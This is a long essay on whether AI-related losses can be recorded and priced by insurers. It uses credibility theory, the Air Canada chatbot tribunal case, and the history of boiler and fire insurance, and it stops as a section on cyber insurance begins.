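# Whether AI Losses Are Frequent and Visible Enough for Insurers to Learn From

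## What an insurer needs from a record of losses

An insurer takes on a policyholder's risk of loss in return for a premium. It cannot tell which policyholders will suffer losses in a given year, but it can often predict their total losses quite closely if there are many policyholders and their losses are mostly independent of one another. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, called it an apparent paradox that an insurer usually becomes more stable as it takes on more uncertainties. The law of large numbers explains why. As the number of independent losses grows, their average tends to get closer to its expected value.

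To use that law, an insurer has to estimate the expected value, usually from a record of what past losses cost. Insurers of boilers and buildings had such records and could compare what they charged with what they paid out. Whether insurers have comparable records for AI losses depends a good deal on the kind of loss.

Some AI losses are ordinary, such as when a chatbot quotes the wrong refund terms or a cloned voice persuades a clerk to wire money to a thief. Losses like these are common but poorly recorded. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the insurer Allianz, but AI does not reach the top 20 in insurance claims data. Allianz says this is because AI losses are "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute."

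At the other extreme, there is no loss history for catastrophic failures of the most capable general models, which come from a handful of companies called frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, has estimated the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That may be a sensible guess, but it isn't based on a record of past catastrophes.

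### Harm, loss, claim and incident

A small Canadian dispute shows how much information can be lost between something going wrong and an insurer hearing of it. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction, was refused, and took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the adjudicator held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him.

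The harm was the overpayment, which existed whether or not anyone noticed it. The loss is that harm expressed in money, and the amount can be hard to determine even with both receipts. Moffatt asked for $880, but the tribunal calculated $650.88 because the $380 fare Moffatt used as a benchmark left out taxes and airport charges that any passenger would have paid.

In insurance, a claim is a demand that an insurer pay for a loss under a policy. Moffatt made a demand on Air Canada, and the decision mentions no insurer. The whole award, with interest and fees, was $812.02, probably far below the deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) on any liability policy a large airline would buy. Insurers therefore very likely have no record of the case. It did become an incident, meaning a reported event in which an AI system was involved in harm or nearly caused it, because the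 tribunal published its reasons and journalists reported them. If any other customers got the same answer, paid full fare and let the matter go, their harm was not recorded anywhere.

Readers of the decision also cannot tell whether a language model or scripted replies produced the error. The tribunal remarked that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The trade press still cites the dispute as an early AI loss.

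### From losses to a premium

Pricing starts with exposure, the amount of insured activity that could produce losses. In *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for actuaries (the statisticians who price insurance), Mahler and Dean (2001) give a simple example. If 200 cars generate $80,000 of claims in a year, the expected loss cost is $400 per car-year. This equals frequency, the number of losses per unit of exposure, multiplied by severity, the average cost of a loss. If those cars had 20 accidents, the frequency was 0.1 per car-year and the severity was $4,000.

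The same arithmetic works for chatbots. Suppose an insurer covers a group of deployers (companies that use an AI system in their own products or work) whose chatbots hold 10 million customer conversations a year. If 200 of those conversations lead to a claim and the average payment is $650, the frequency is 20 claims per million conversations. The expected loss cost is $13,000 per million conversations, or 1.3 cents per conversation.

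The premium has to be higher than the expected loss cost. According to *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015), an insurer adds a loading for expenses, plus safety loadings for the risk that losses will fluctuate around their expected value and the risk that the estimate of that value is wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, adds a loading for accumulation, meaning many losses across separate policies from one shared cause. When there is little loss data, the loading for a wrong estimate can easily exceed the expected loss cost. Insurers may also reduce cover. Biener and colleagues describe cyber insurers who dealt with uncertain average losses by setting high deductibles and low maximum payments.

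Now suppose the number of chatbot claims doubles from 200 to 400 while the number of conversations rises from 10 million to 40 million. Frequency has fallen by half, from 20 claims per million conversations to 10, but an insurer that looked only at the count would raise its price when it should cut it. Nearly all public tallies of AI harm have this problem, because they count harms without measuring use. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), for example, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, which are numerators without a denominator. AI use has also been growing fast. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, cite a McKinsey survey in which the share of firms using generative AI rose from 33% to 71% in about two years, and that share doesn't measure how heavily each firm uses it.

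An insurer also has to choose a unit of exposure. Motor insurers use car-years, and some other lines use payroll or sales. For AI, the candidates include conversations, completed tasks and the money that passes through a system. A good unit rises in proportion to expected losses. The number of conversations is an imperfect unit because a conversation about opening hours carries less risk than one about a mortgage.

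### Claims that arrive late

Even with a good denominator, the most recent years look better than they are, because losses take time to enter the record. Moffatt's dispute took fifteen months from the chatbot's answer to the tribunal's order, though it was small and both sides handled it without lawyers. Serious liability cases take much longer.

Delays in the arrival of claims can make a constant claim frequency appear to fall. Suppose 30% of the claims from each year's events arrive that year, 40% the next year and 30% the year after. Suppose also that exposure doubles annually while the true frequency stays the same, so that the events of three successive years eventually produce 100, 200 and 400 claims. At the end of the third year, the insurer has received 100, 140 and 120 of those claims. The record looks almost flat, although the eventual number of claims has quadrupled, and the frequency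 per unit of exposure appears to have fallen by 70%.

Actuaries correct for this by scaling up the claim counts for recent years. If 30% of claims usually arrive in the first year, they would project a total of 400 from 120 first-year claims. But they have to estimate that 30% from older years whose claims have all arrived. A new line of business has few such years, and the old pattern may not hold if courts or customers are changing how fast they react to AI errors.

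### How many claims are enough

Suppose the insurer has counted its claims properly and divided by the right exposure. How far should it trust the result? Actuaries express the answer as a weight, credibility, written Z, which runs from 0 to 1:

Estimate = Z × (observed rate) + (1 − Z) × (prior estimate)

In one of Mahler and Dean's examples, the current workers' compensation rate for carpenters is $10 per $100 of payroll, and recent losses suggest a rate of $5. The rate falls to $5 if Z, the weight given to recent losses, is 1, and stays at $10 if Z is 0.

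The classical method begins by asking how much data would deserve a Z of 1. If claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A record with an expected n claims then has a standard deviation of √n, which as a share of n is 1/√n. At 100 claims that is 10%. The insurer decides how close it wants to be and how often, and a common choice is to be within 5% of the true frequency with 90% probability. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, 1.645/√n must come down to 0.05:

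n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

With 100 claims the chance of being that close is only 38%, and with 10 claims it is about 13%.

Dividing the standard of 1,082 claims by the expected claim frequency gives the amount of exposure an insurer needs. Mahler and Dean use the example of a homeowners' line with 0.04 claims per house-year, which needs about 27,000 house-years. The imaginary chatbot line, at 20 claims per million conversations, needs about 54 million conversations, which a few large deployers might supply in months. The standard is impractical for catastrophes, because if each frontier developer had a 1% chance of a disaster every year, 1,082 disasters would take about 108,000 developer-years.

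An insurer with fewer claims than the standard gives its own data partial weight by the square-root rule:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

Fifty claims give a Z of about 0.21. If the prior estimate for the chatbots was 20 claims per million and the 50 claims suggest a rate of 30 per million, the new estimate is about 22. The rule reduces the random error that a small record adds to the estimate to the amount a full record would have added.

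Nearly four-fifths of that answer comes from the prior estimate, which seems harmless to the method's users only because the prior is usually sound. The carpenters' $10 was a rate already in use in an established line of insurance. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) states that systematic claim histories do not yet exist. It uses cyber claims and software failures as rough checks on the size of losses, and says explicitly that they are not estimates of how often losses occur. When Z is low in this case, the price depends mostly on judgment.

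The figure of 1,082 claims is a convention, and an insurer can choose a looser standard. To estimate the frequency to within 30% of its true value, with the same 90% probability, an insurer needs only 30 claims. That would be poor precision for motor insurance, but a large advance for a risk whose frequency experts might now misjudge by a factor of ten.

### When the size of losses varies

All of this concerns how often losses occur. An insurer pays in money, and a few huge losses can swamp any number of small ones. To estimate total cost with the same precision, the standard rises to

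1,082 × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of severity divided by its mean. At a CV of 2 the insurer needs 5,410 claims. At a CV of 10 it needs about 109,000.

A CV of 10 is realistic. Biener and colleagues collected 994 cyber losses of at least $100,000 from a database of publicly reported operational losses. The mean was $40.53 million and the standard deviation $443.88 million, which gives a CV of about 11 and a standard of roughly 131,000 claims. By the square-root rule, those 994 losses would have a credibility of about 0.09 for total cost and 0.96 for frequency, if the exposure behind them were known. One entry, a money-laundering case at the Bank of China in 2005, makes up a third of the total, so the mean would be about a third lower without it. If anything, the formula overstates credibility here, because it relies on a normal approximation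 that works badly when severities are this skewed.

Insurers partly remedy this by capping the losses they feed into the calculation, which lowers the CV, and by capping what they pay. A policy limit of $50 million would have covered 92% of the cyber losses in full. An insurer can therefore learn the cost of the capped part of a risk quite well while knowing little about losses above the cap. Those losses stay with policyholders, victims or the state, and in a catastrophe they make up nearly all of the total.

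### Five conditions, and Berliner's nine criteria

An insurer can learn from a record of losses to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. There are enough events for the pattern to show through chance.
2. The insurer knows the exposure that produced them.
3. People notice the losses and trace them to their cause.
4. The risk stays much the same between the years on record and the year that the insurer is pricing.
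5. The losses are reasonably independent of one another.

Hinton reports that many AI losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover. The totals for those lines still include these losses, so an insurer can keep its overall prices roughly right. But it cannot tell how much AI contributed, or charge heavy users of AI more than light ones. Losses that nobody notices are missing from every total, so the insurer cannot account for them even in its overall prices.

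An insurer can build a larger record of losses by pooling several years of data, but the risk may change over that time. A homeowners' insurer that wants 27,000 house-years can pool years because houses change slowly. Biener and colleagues warn that past cyber data can mislead once the underlying risk has shifted, and the summary of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that traditional actuarial modelling will struggle with the pace of frontier AI. An insurer of chatbots that pools three years of claims may be averaging over several generations of model. However, exposure to everyday AI errors is so large that enough events could in principle accumulate within the life of one model, if someone counted them.

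The number of claims an insurer needs depends on whether the claims are independent. *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* (1972) points out that the standard of 1,082 claims is acceptable only for independent Poisson claims from a homogeneous population, and that real differences among policyholders make the estimate less precise. Shared causes reduce its precision much more. Suppose every fault in a widely used model produces 100 claims at once. The variance of the count is then 100 times its mean, and the standard rises from 1,082 claims to 108,200, or 1,082 separate faults. A file of 5,000 claims would represent only 50 events. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify reliance on a few underlying models as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one upstream failure can hit many of them together.

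These conditions overlap with the older and broader criteria that Berliner proposed in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* for whether private insurers can cover a risk at all. Biener and colleagues list nine, and the right-hand column below shows what a record of losses contributes to each.

| Criterion | Requirement | What loss data contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss occurrence | Losses independent and predictable | Frequency, and signs of shared causes |
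| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | A lower bound only |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Severity |
| Loss exposure | Large | The number of loss events a year |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Some evidence, if files describe safeguards |
| Insurance premium | Covers costs, and buyers can afford it | The expected loss cost |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Little |
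| Public policy | Consistent with society's values | None |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | None |

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once insured, and adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to be more eager to buy insurance. "Loss exposure" here means the number of loss events, not the denominator of a rate, which is also called exposure.

Berliner's list, unlike the other, concerns whether an insurer can sell cover. A risk may have an excellent record and still fail, for instance because the law forbids insuring it. An insurer may also be able to cover a risk with a weak record by limiting what it pays. Generative AI does badly on Berliner's criteria that depend on data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance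 research body, found that generative AI fails outright on loss frequency, maximum loss and information asymmetry.

### Learning what to charge and learning what prevents losses

If the chatbot insurer gathers its 1,082 claims, it will know that a million conversations cost about $13,000. It can stay solvent with that figure even if it doesn't know why the chatbots make mistakes. The cause might be outdated policy pages, a weak model or missing checks on what the chatbot promises. But a deployer charged by volume can lower its premium only by holding fewer conversations, so the price gives it no reason to make them more accurate.

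*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws the same distinction between activity, such as the miles a motorist drives, and care, such as how cautiously the motorist drives. Trout writes that insurers often find care harder to assess and so harder to reward. This concession carries more weight because he works at AIUC and argues in the article that insurers can reduce harm under the right conditions. CSIS believes that cyber insurance went wrong on this point, maturing over some 20 years without the means of verification that would have let underwriters discipline risk as well as price it.

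A single well-described failure can suggest a precaution even when it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Moffatt's case is one event with no denominator, but anyone who reads it can see that it is worth testing a chatbot's answers against the company's own published terms. Air Canada's representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

To find out whether a precaution works, an insurer again needs a sufficient number of claims, though often a smaller one. Suppose half the exposure has a safeguard that halves the frequency of claims. On average, 60 claims would then split 40 to 20. If the safeguard had no effect, chance would produce a gap that wide only once or twice in a hundred tries. If the safeguard cut claims by a tenth, the insurer would need around 2,400 claims to see the effect as clearly. The insurer must also know which policyholders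 had the safeguard, including those who never made a claim, and must allow for the likelihood that careful companies adopt safeguards first. Claims files that record only the date, amount and line of cover are enough to set a price but not to make this comparison.

The imbalance is even greater for catastrophic failures. Investigators could learn a lot about prevention from a single accident or near miss, but their findings would give an insurer almost no data for calculating how often such failures happen.

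## What boiler and fire insurers learned from

Boilers and buildings are the standard examples of risks that insurers learned to price and then helped to make safer. According to papers that underwriters and actuaries wrote at the time, insurers learned from losses whether their prices were about right in total and which broad classes of customer cost more than others. But most of what they knew about why a particular boiler might burst or building might burn came from inspectors and engineers, and many prices were based on judgment that nobody had checked against losses.

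### Rates set before there was a record

The American boiler insurance business began in 1866 with the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a talk Fitch gave to actuaries in 1916, describes the company's methods and traces the idea of boiler insurance to England. After a disastrous explosion there in 1854, an association was founded in Manchester that inspected boilers but did not insure them. The first company to offer both inspection and insurance opened in 1859, so Hartford's founders had at most seven years of other companies' losses to study.

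Fitch called this experience "meager" and thought the founders had probably relied mostly on their own judgment of what inspections and explosions would cost. They charged an annual premium of 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured, with a minimum of $30. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 at 80 pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. Charging more for higher pressure made engineering sense, but Fitch mentions no loss data behind the higher rates, and pressure stopped being an important factor in the early 1880s.

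By the time the percentage plan ended in 1913, the average rate had fallen below 1%, and some customers paid less than half of 1%. Rates may have fallen partly because Hartford learned from good results, but coverage and competition had also changed. Early policies insured each boiler for a small fixed sum, while later ones covered a whole plant for much more, and the last dollar of a large policy is less likely to be needed than the first dollar of a small one. Hartford had lost the monopoly it held for its first seventeen years, and thirteen companies were selling boiler insurance by 1916.

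Insurers normally started with a guess. Kulp wrote in 1950, in *The Rate-Making Process in Property and Casualty Insurance*, that the pioneers of a new kind of insurance naturally set rates too high, because nobody yet knows the costs and the insurer must stay solvent. Rates that divide the cost fairly among customers come later, once insurers have enough experience to support them.

HSB, as the Hartford company is now called, says its founders' main motive was prevention. In the 1850s, American boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days. A group of young Hartford businessmen reasoned that an insurance policy would give owners a reason to accept inspection and guarantee that it was done well. The company's account may flatter its founders, but spending records support it, since about half of all premium income went to inspection by 1916.

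### Defects and explosions

That money paid for inspections that found 1,685,920 defects in the ten years to 1915, by Fitch's figures. Inspectors judged 184,240 of them, about 11%, to be dangerous, which took a good deal of engineering judgment. In 1915 they found scale stuck to the inside of boilers 42,673 times and called it dangerous in fewer than 4% of cases, but they called defective tubes dangerous in 44% of cases. They classed all forty boilers without a pressure gauge as dangerous.

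Hartford Steam Boiler also kept a national tally of explosions. For 1889, its journal, *The Locomotive*, lists 180 exploded boilers, 304 people killed and 433 injured. That year the company's inspectors reported 105,187 defects, 8,420 of them dangerous, and condemned 478 boilers. The inspectors thus recorded about 47 dangerous defects for every explosion in the national tally.

The ratio shows which kind of evidence was plentiful, but it is not the chance that a dangerous defect leads to an explosion, because the defects came from boilers that Hartford inspected and the explosions came from the whole country, including boilers no insurer had inspected. The editors relied largely on newspapers, whose accounts they found rather indefinite. They heard of an explosion on 31 October 1889 too late to list it under that month, and few of the entries around it give a cost in money. The tally also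 didn't include a count of the boilers in use. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites 170 explosions in 1880, from the same company's records. If the country had many more boilers by 1889, as seems likely, the rate of explosions had fallen, but the tally alone is not enough to establish that.

*Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, an earlier report published in Scientific American in April 1869, compares defects and losses among the same boilers. It gives the Hartford president's figures for a single month, when the company had 2,500 boilers in its care. Inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair. The month's only loss was slight damage to one boiler in Providence.

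One month is a tiny sample, but it shows the rough scale. At one loss a month, Hartford would have needed 90 years to reach the conventional standard of 1,082 claims. At that month's rates, it would have recorded that many defects in five months and that many dangerous defects in about three and a half years.

To set premiums based on defects, however, an insurer has to know how often an unrepaired defect leads to an explosion. Hartford could not easily learn this because, according to the 1869 account, it insured boilers only once they were in good repair and had condemned ones replaced. The more reliably it acted on its inspectors' findings, the less it could observe what would have happened otherwise. Hartford could use its defect files to guide prevention, but not in place of a loss rate.

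The files are hard to interpret even as a measure of danger. Between 1906 and 1915 the number of dangerous defects rose by 46%, while all defects rose by only 14%. Boilers may have been getting worse, inspectors may have become stricter, or the company may have been taking on older plants. Fitch's table doesn't include the number of boilers inspected, so it can't show which explanation is right.

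Inspectors did not need statistics of that kind because the physics of the most common faults was clear enough. In one case from the 1869 report, an inspector tested a corroded plate by tapping it with a hammer and broke a hole through it. Several inspectors had found similar faults in places where the law already required a yearly inspection. The legal test only put the boiler under water pressure, so it missed scale and internal corrosion.

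Fitch wrote that the loss ratio (losses divided by premiums) had declined among inspected boilers, and that cutting the inspection budget risked a disproportionate rise in losses. He gave no figures for this, and he was not a neutral witness. His best evidence concerns railway locomotives, whose boilers were mostly uninsured. Locomotives had an excessive number of accidents until the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, began to require its approval of their design, construction and inspection. Explosions then fell noticeably. Fitch had only a year or two of figures, but they suggest that inspection prevented explosions whether or not an insurer was involved.

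### What boiler losses did teach

Losses did differ between some kinds of customer. Fitch treated frequency and severity separately, and different trades stood out on each. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had considerably more explosions, relative to their numbers, than street railways and power companies, which he blamed partly on poor care. But street railways, power companies, and iron and steel works had above-average loss ratios. Underwriters suspected that sharp swings in load were to blame at street railway power plants. Boilers used only for heating cost much less than boilers used for power.

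An engineer might have guessed some of this. It is harder to see how anyone could have ranked steel works against sawmills without a record of payments, so this much of the learning did come from losses. It amounts to a handful of broad classes after fifty years. Fitch attached no numbers to the differences, and the formula that he thought perhaps the best yet devised for basic premiums has no term for the customer's trade:

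Premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

Here N is the number of boilers, M is the sum insured in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for how far inspectors must travel in the district. A plant with two boilers and $20,000 of cover would pay $50 + $40 + $4 = $94, before L. The $50 pays for inspection and overheads, with a loading that Fitch described as somewhat arbitrary, so only the remaining $44 is for losses.

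The formula also shows how rare serious losses were. For a plant with one boiler, it allows $2.10 per $1,000 of cover for losses. If every loss were total, that would pay for one loss about every 480 years. Most losses were partial and so more frequent, but an insurer with a few thousand boilers would still have needed a long time to test the figure.

### Brockton and the catastrophe hazard

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed, fire broke out within minutes, and 58 people died. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the boiler had been inspected and insured since it was built in 1891, and Hartford's inspector had found nothing wrong with it on 28 December 1904. The probable cause was a crack in a riveted seam where two plates overlapped. Such a crack starts out of sight between the plates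 and can run deep along the joint before it breaks through anywhere.

Hartford had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors and three from insurance companies, testified at the inquest that no known test would have found it. The district attorney put the moral blame on whoever had devised that type of boiler. Inspectors already knew that overlapping seams could crack. The disaster showed that the inspection system, on which insurers spent half their income, could miss such cracks in a common design.

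Fitch put the property loss at about $250,000. Until a few years before he wrote, insurers had thought about $5,000 of cover per boiler was enough. A policy of that size would have paid for only 2% of the damage, and the claims file would have recorded only that payment. Boiler insurers' records therefore understated their worst accidents, because the policy limits that kept insurers solvent also capped the losses they recorded.

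By 1916 some policies covered several hundred thousand dollars. Fitch warned that one calamity under such a policy could easily push the loss ratio beyond anything in the record. He thought trying to predict such a loss from the record was as futile as trying to predict the date and damage of an earthquake from earlier earthquakes, and that the wisest course was to provide the best possible inspection. (Insurers have since learned to price earthquakes and hurricanes with models of the physical hazard.) The last term of his formula, 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler, was partly meant to cover what he called "that very illusive thing", and accounts for $4 of the $94 in the example above.

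So fifty years of boiler insurance had produced no estimate of the catastrophe hazard. Insurers coped by limiting their cover at first and later by passing part of the larger policies to reinsurers, who insure insurers. They could survive being wrong because even the worst boiler explosion destroyed only one factory and its surroundings.

### Fire rates before fire statistics

Fire companies had also insured the Brockton factory, at a rate The Locomotive understood to be rather low. The factory had automatic sprinklers, but they failed when the falling building broke their pipes. The method that produced low rates for factories with sprinklers had developed largely without loss data.

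Commercial fire insurance dates from shortly after the Great Fire of London in 1666. As Hardy pointed out in *Some Random Thoughts Concerning Fire Insurance* (1924), whoever sold the first policy had no experience of insured property to go by. Insurers charged two rates, one for wooden buildings and one for brick or stone. About half a century later, they sorted properties by use into common, hazardous and extra hazardous. By then they had seen fires in insured buildings, but Hardy thought they had relied on general observation and had not tried to collect exact data. This rough system lasted for more than a hundred years. According to Hurley's *Commercial Fire Insurance Ratemaking Procedures*, Horace Binney was still complaining in 1852, at the centenary of a Philadelphia fire insurer, that it had to estimate risks and premiums from defective knowledge.

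Steam-powered factories made the old classes too crude, because two mills in the same trade could burn very differently. Insurers responded with the schedule, a list of charges for a building's bad features and credits for its good ones. Hardy had a copy of an early schedule that Manchester insurers used for cotton mills in 1842. It filled one side of a page, but by his time the schedule for cotton mills ran to about eight pages.

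American insurers developed the idea further. F. C. Moore published a widely copied schedule for commercial buildings in 1893, and A. F. Dean published the full version of another in 1904. Dean's schedule expressed hazards relative to one another, so a rating bureau could raise or lower its rates to match local losses while keeping the same proportions between them. These bureaus set rates for many insurers and sent engineers to survey each large building.

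### How a schedule priced a stairwell

Suppose a bureau starts with a key rate of 40 cents per $100 of cover for a certain kind of warehouse. An engineer finds an open stairwell, through which fire could climb from floor to floor, and adds 10 cents. He adds 6 cents because the building is tall and takes off 8 cents for sprinklers. The owner pays 48 cents. (The figures are invented, but the procedure is the standard one.)

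The schedule priced an engineer's judgment of how much a feature would help a fire to start or spread. The 10 cents for an open stairwell did not come from comparing losses in warehouses with and without one. Longley-Cook wrote in *Notes on Some Actuarial Problems of Property Insurance* (1959) that statistical methods could not be used to set the charge for an unprotected floor opening, or practically any other charge or credit in fire insurance.

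Insurers afterwards adjusted their rates using the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to paying losses. Kulp gives an example from glass insurance in New York. The rates assumed a loss ratio of 42.3%, but the actual ratio over five years was 36.2%, which implied a rate cut of about 15%. However, insurers had already reduced their rates during those years. Adjusting for this raised the ratio to 39.5%, which implied a cut of 7%, and the regulator approved about 6%.

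In the warehouse example, suppose the bureau had allowed for losses of 50% of premiums and the class lost 60%. The bureau would raise every rate in the class by a fifth, and the charge for the stairwell would go from 10 cents to 12, without anyone having learned anything about stairwells. If the right charge was 16 cents for an open stairwell and nothing for height, owners of buildings with both features would still be paying the right total, and a class made up mostly of such buildings would have a good loss ratio. Such an error could last indefinitely, and Longley-Cook believed that the judgment in the rates did last that way.

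People in the business disagreed about how far even the key rate was based on losses. Hardy quotes Willis Robb, who managed New York's rating organisation, as saying that the known fire losses of a territory or class determined the key rate. Longley-Cook found no statistical basis for it. The two views are closer than they seem, because decades of percentage corrections would move a key rate that began as a guess towards the right level. No comparable process corrected the individual charges.

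Some insurers defended this arrangement on principle. One rating organisation told Hardy to imagine identical kitchens in a restaurant, a department store and a hotel. In a given period, the store's kitchen might start a fire, lightning might strike the restaurant, and the hotel might have no loss. Insurers that based rates on each class's losses would then charge three different prices for the same cooking hazard. The organisation concluded that insurers had to classify hazards by studying what causes or slows a fire, and that loss experience was useful only for dividing the cost along very broad lines. This is a good argument against relying on small samples, but it is weaker as a claim that no amount of loss data could ever help, because chance events like these tend to even out as records grow.

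Fires were too rare for the records to grow quickly. *Problems of Fire Insurance Rate Making* (Longley-Cook, 1951) includes a calculation for a house near a fire service, where the premium might be as little as 8 cents a year per $100 of insurance. If half the premium goes on losses and every fire is total, such a house burns down once in 2,500 years on average. On those assumptions, an insurer would need about 2.7 million house-years to collect 1,082 fires. The whole industry could easily record that many fires for houses, but not for warehouses of a certain height with open stairwells.

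Insurers needed loss data to tell which of the experts' judgments were right, and when they had enough, it sometimes proved the experts wrong. In many states, insurers charged the same rate for a house without fire protection as for its contents, because they assumed any fire there would destroy both. Longley-Cook's figures from across the country implied that contents should cost about 1.4 times as much to insure as the building, whether or not the house had fire protection. The same figures roughly supported the traditional difference in rates between brick and timber houses.

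### Pooling the record

The national statistics existed because regulators asked for them. *Statistics of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*, Finnegan's history from the mid-1950s, begins with a May 1912 circular in which New York's insurance superintendent requested each company's losses by class back to 1900. Fourteen states already required some kind of report, but there was no common form. In 1915, almost 250 years after the Great Fire of London, the National Board, an association of fire insurers, set up an Actuarial Bureau to collect the figures.

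The Bureau first had to learn how finely to classify buildings. It began with 584 classes of occupancy and soon found that figures for such narrow classes were of limited value. It cut the number to 154 in 1918 and, in stages, to 26 in 1932. Those classes proved too broad because they mixed businesses with different hazards. The industry expanded the list to 100 classes in 1946, and a revised version with 115 followed in 1947. Adding classes makes the buildings in each one more alike but leaves fewer fires per class to learn from, and the Board took three decades to find a tolerable compromise.

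Even 115 classes spread the losses thinly. The Board also divided its figures by state, three types of construction and two levels of protection, which makes about 33,000 cells for 48 states. Hurley counts 207,464 fire losses outside dwellings in 1964, or about six per cell. Most were small. The 7.9% that cost $5,000 or more made up 83.4% of all payments, and there was only about one for every two cells. Longley-Cook found in 1951 that the 28 smallest classes together brought in 1% of premiums.

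The Board had more trouble with its denominator. The original plan called for data on both losses and amounts at risk (the value of the insured property), which would have given a true loss rate. But customers changed their policies so often during the term that companies found it practically impossible to keep the amounts accurate, and policies that ran for several years complicated matters further. The figures fell into disuse, and the last state to require them stopped doing so in 1942.

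Premiums replaced amounts at risk. They are easier to count, but they depend on the insurer's own prices. If a bureau doubles a rate and the same buildings burn, the loss ratio halves although the hazard is unchanged. An insurer can use the ratio to decide whether to charge more or less overall, but learns much less from it about how often buildings burn. Longley-Cook wanted to bring back amounts at risk, at least for houses, so that actuaries could calculate the cost of losses directly.

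The loss figures also had problems. Claims adjusters recorded each loss and its cause on a standard form. State fire marshals used copies in their prevention work, and the forms were satisfactory for that purpose from the beginning. But the Bureau's total of the payments for a state seldom if ever matched the companies' annual accounts, and from 1939 it required a separate summary that did. The list of causes dated from 1915, and new industrial processes had made it less useful by 1953, when the Board replaced it with one code for what started the fire and another for what caught fire.

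Insurers could learn things from pooled losses that no company could learn from its own. They habitually shared large commercial risks among themselves, so even the biggest insurer had too little experience to work out what a deductible would save. In 1961 and 1962 the industry's actuaries combined some 80,000 losses, worth about $190 million, and used them to recommend discounts for policies with deductibles. Hurley counts this among the first real actuarial research in commercial fire insurance, and suggests 1958 as the year the field began to change. Kulp had remarked in 1950 that, after hundreds of years of fire insurance, the profession of fire actuary did not yet exist.

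### How much of the learning came from losses

Boiler and fire insurers used losses to correct their general level of prices, first from each company's accounts and later from pooled figures. They also used losses to separate broad classes, such as power boilers from heating boilers and brick houses from timber ones. For finer distinctions, they mostly relied on engineering to decide what to charge and what to ask customers to fix. Pooled reporting came late and under pressure from regulators. It improved overall rates long before insurers could use it to test any single charge in a schedule.

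Hartford started selling insurance and doing safety work without a long loss record, which weakens a common objection that AI insurers can't sensibly start without one. For everyday AI errors, insurers could follow tradition by setting a rough first price and correcting it regularly.

But the boiler insurers had advantages that an AI insurer may lack. Their inspectors could look inside the machine, and knew from engineering which faults were dangerous. The main designs changed slowly, so what an inspector learned on one boiler applied to thousands of others for years. Whether an AI insurer can learn as much from tests and near misses depends on whether a fault found in a test predicts harm in use, and on how long the finding stays true after the model changes. A boiler insurer could also survive not knowing how large the worst loss could be, because that loss was a few hundred thousand dollars.

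It is also not certain that the premiums themselves made buildings safer. Robb called schedule rating the most powerful force for reducing fire losses, and said that no architect would finish plans for a great New York office building without consulting the rating organisation. He was probably right about permanent features like fireproof walls. Hardy was more doubtful about everything else. He thought owners tidied up to get a low rate when they bought a policy, then grew careless until it came up for renewal three or five years later. Kulp doubted that insurers could fairly offer discounts large enough to change how customers behaved.

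Hardy's other doubt applies more strongly to AI. He wrote that insurers did not know the proper charge for each feature, so they might press owners on the wrong points. An AI insurer that gives a discount for human review of a chatbot's answers, or for a certain kind of test, would be guessing in the same way. It could not tell from a good loss ratio for the whole line whether the guess was right.

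## What cyber insurance learned from claims on a changing risk

Cyber insurance is the closest modern case of insurers covering a new digital risk before they knew what it would cost. It pays for data breaches, ransom demands and the income a company loses while its computers are down. American insurers have sold it for almost thirty years and now receive tens of thousands of claims a year, so they no longer face the shortage of events that limited boiler and fire statistics. But around 2020 the risk changed faster than insurers could collect claims data on it, and much of what they had learned from earlier claims stopped being true.

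### Pricing by analogy with fire

In *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now*, Wells (2018) interviewed Steven Haase, the Atlanta insurance agent who launched the first cyber policy with the insurer AIG on 15 April 1997. Haase said one of his clients had invented online banking. Most insurers he approached turned him down, and he recalled that nobody had a good way to prevent losses.

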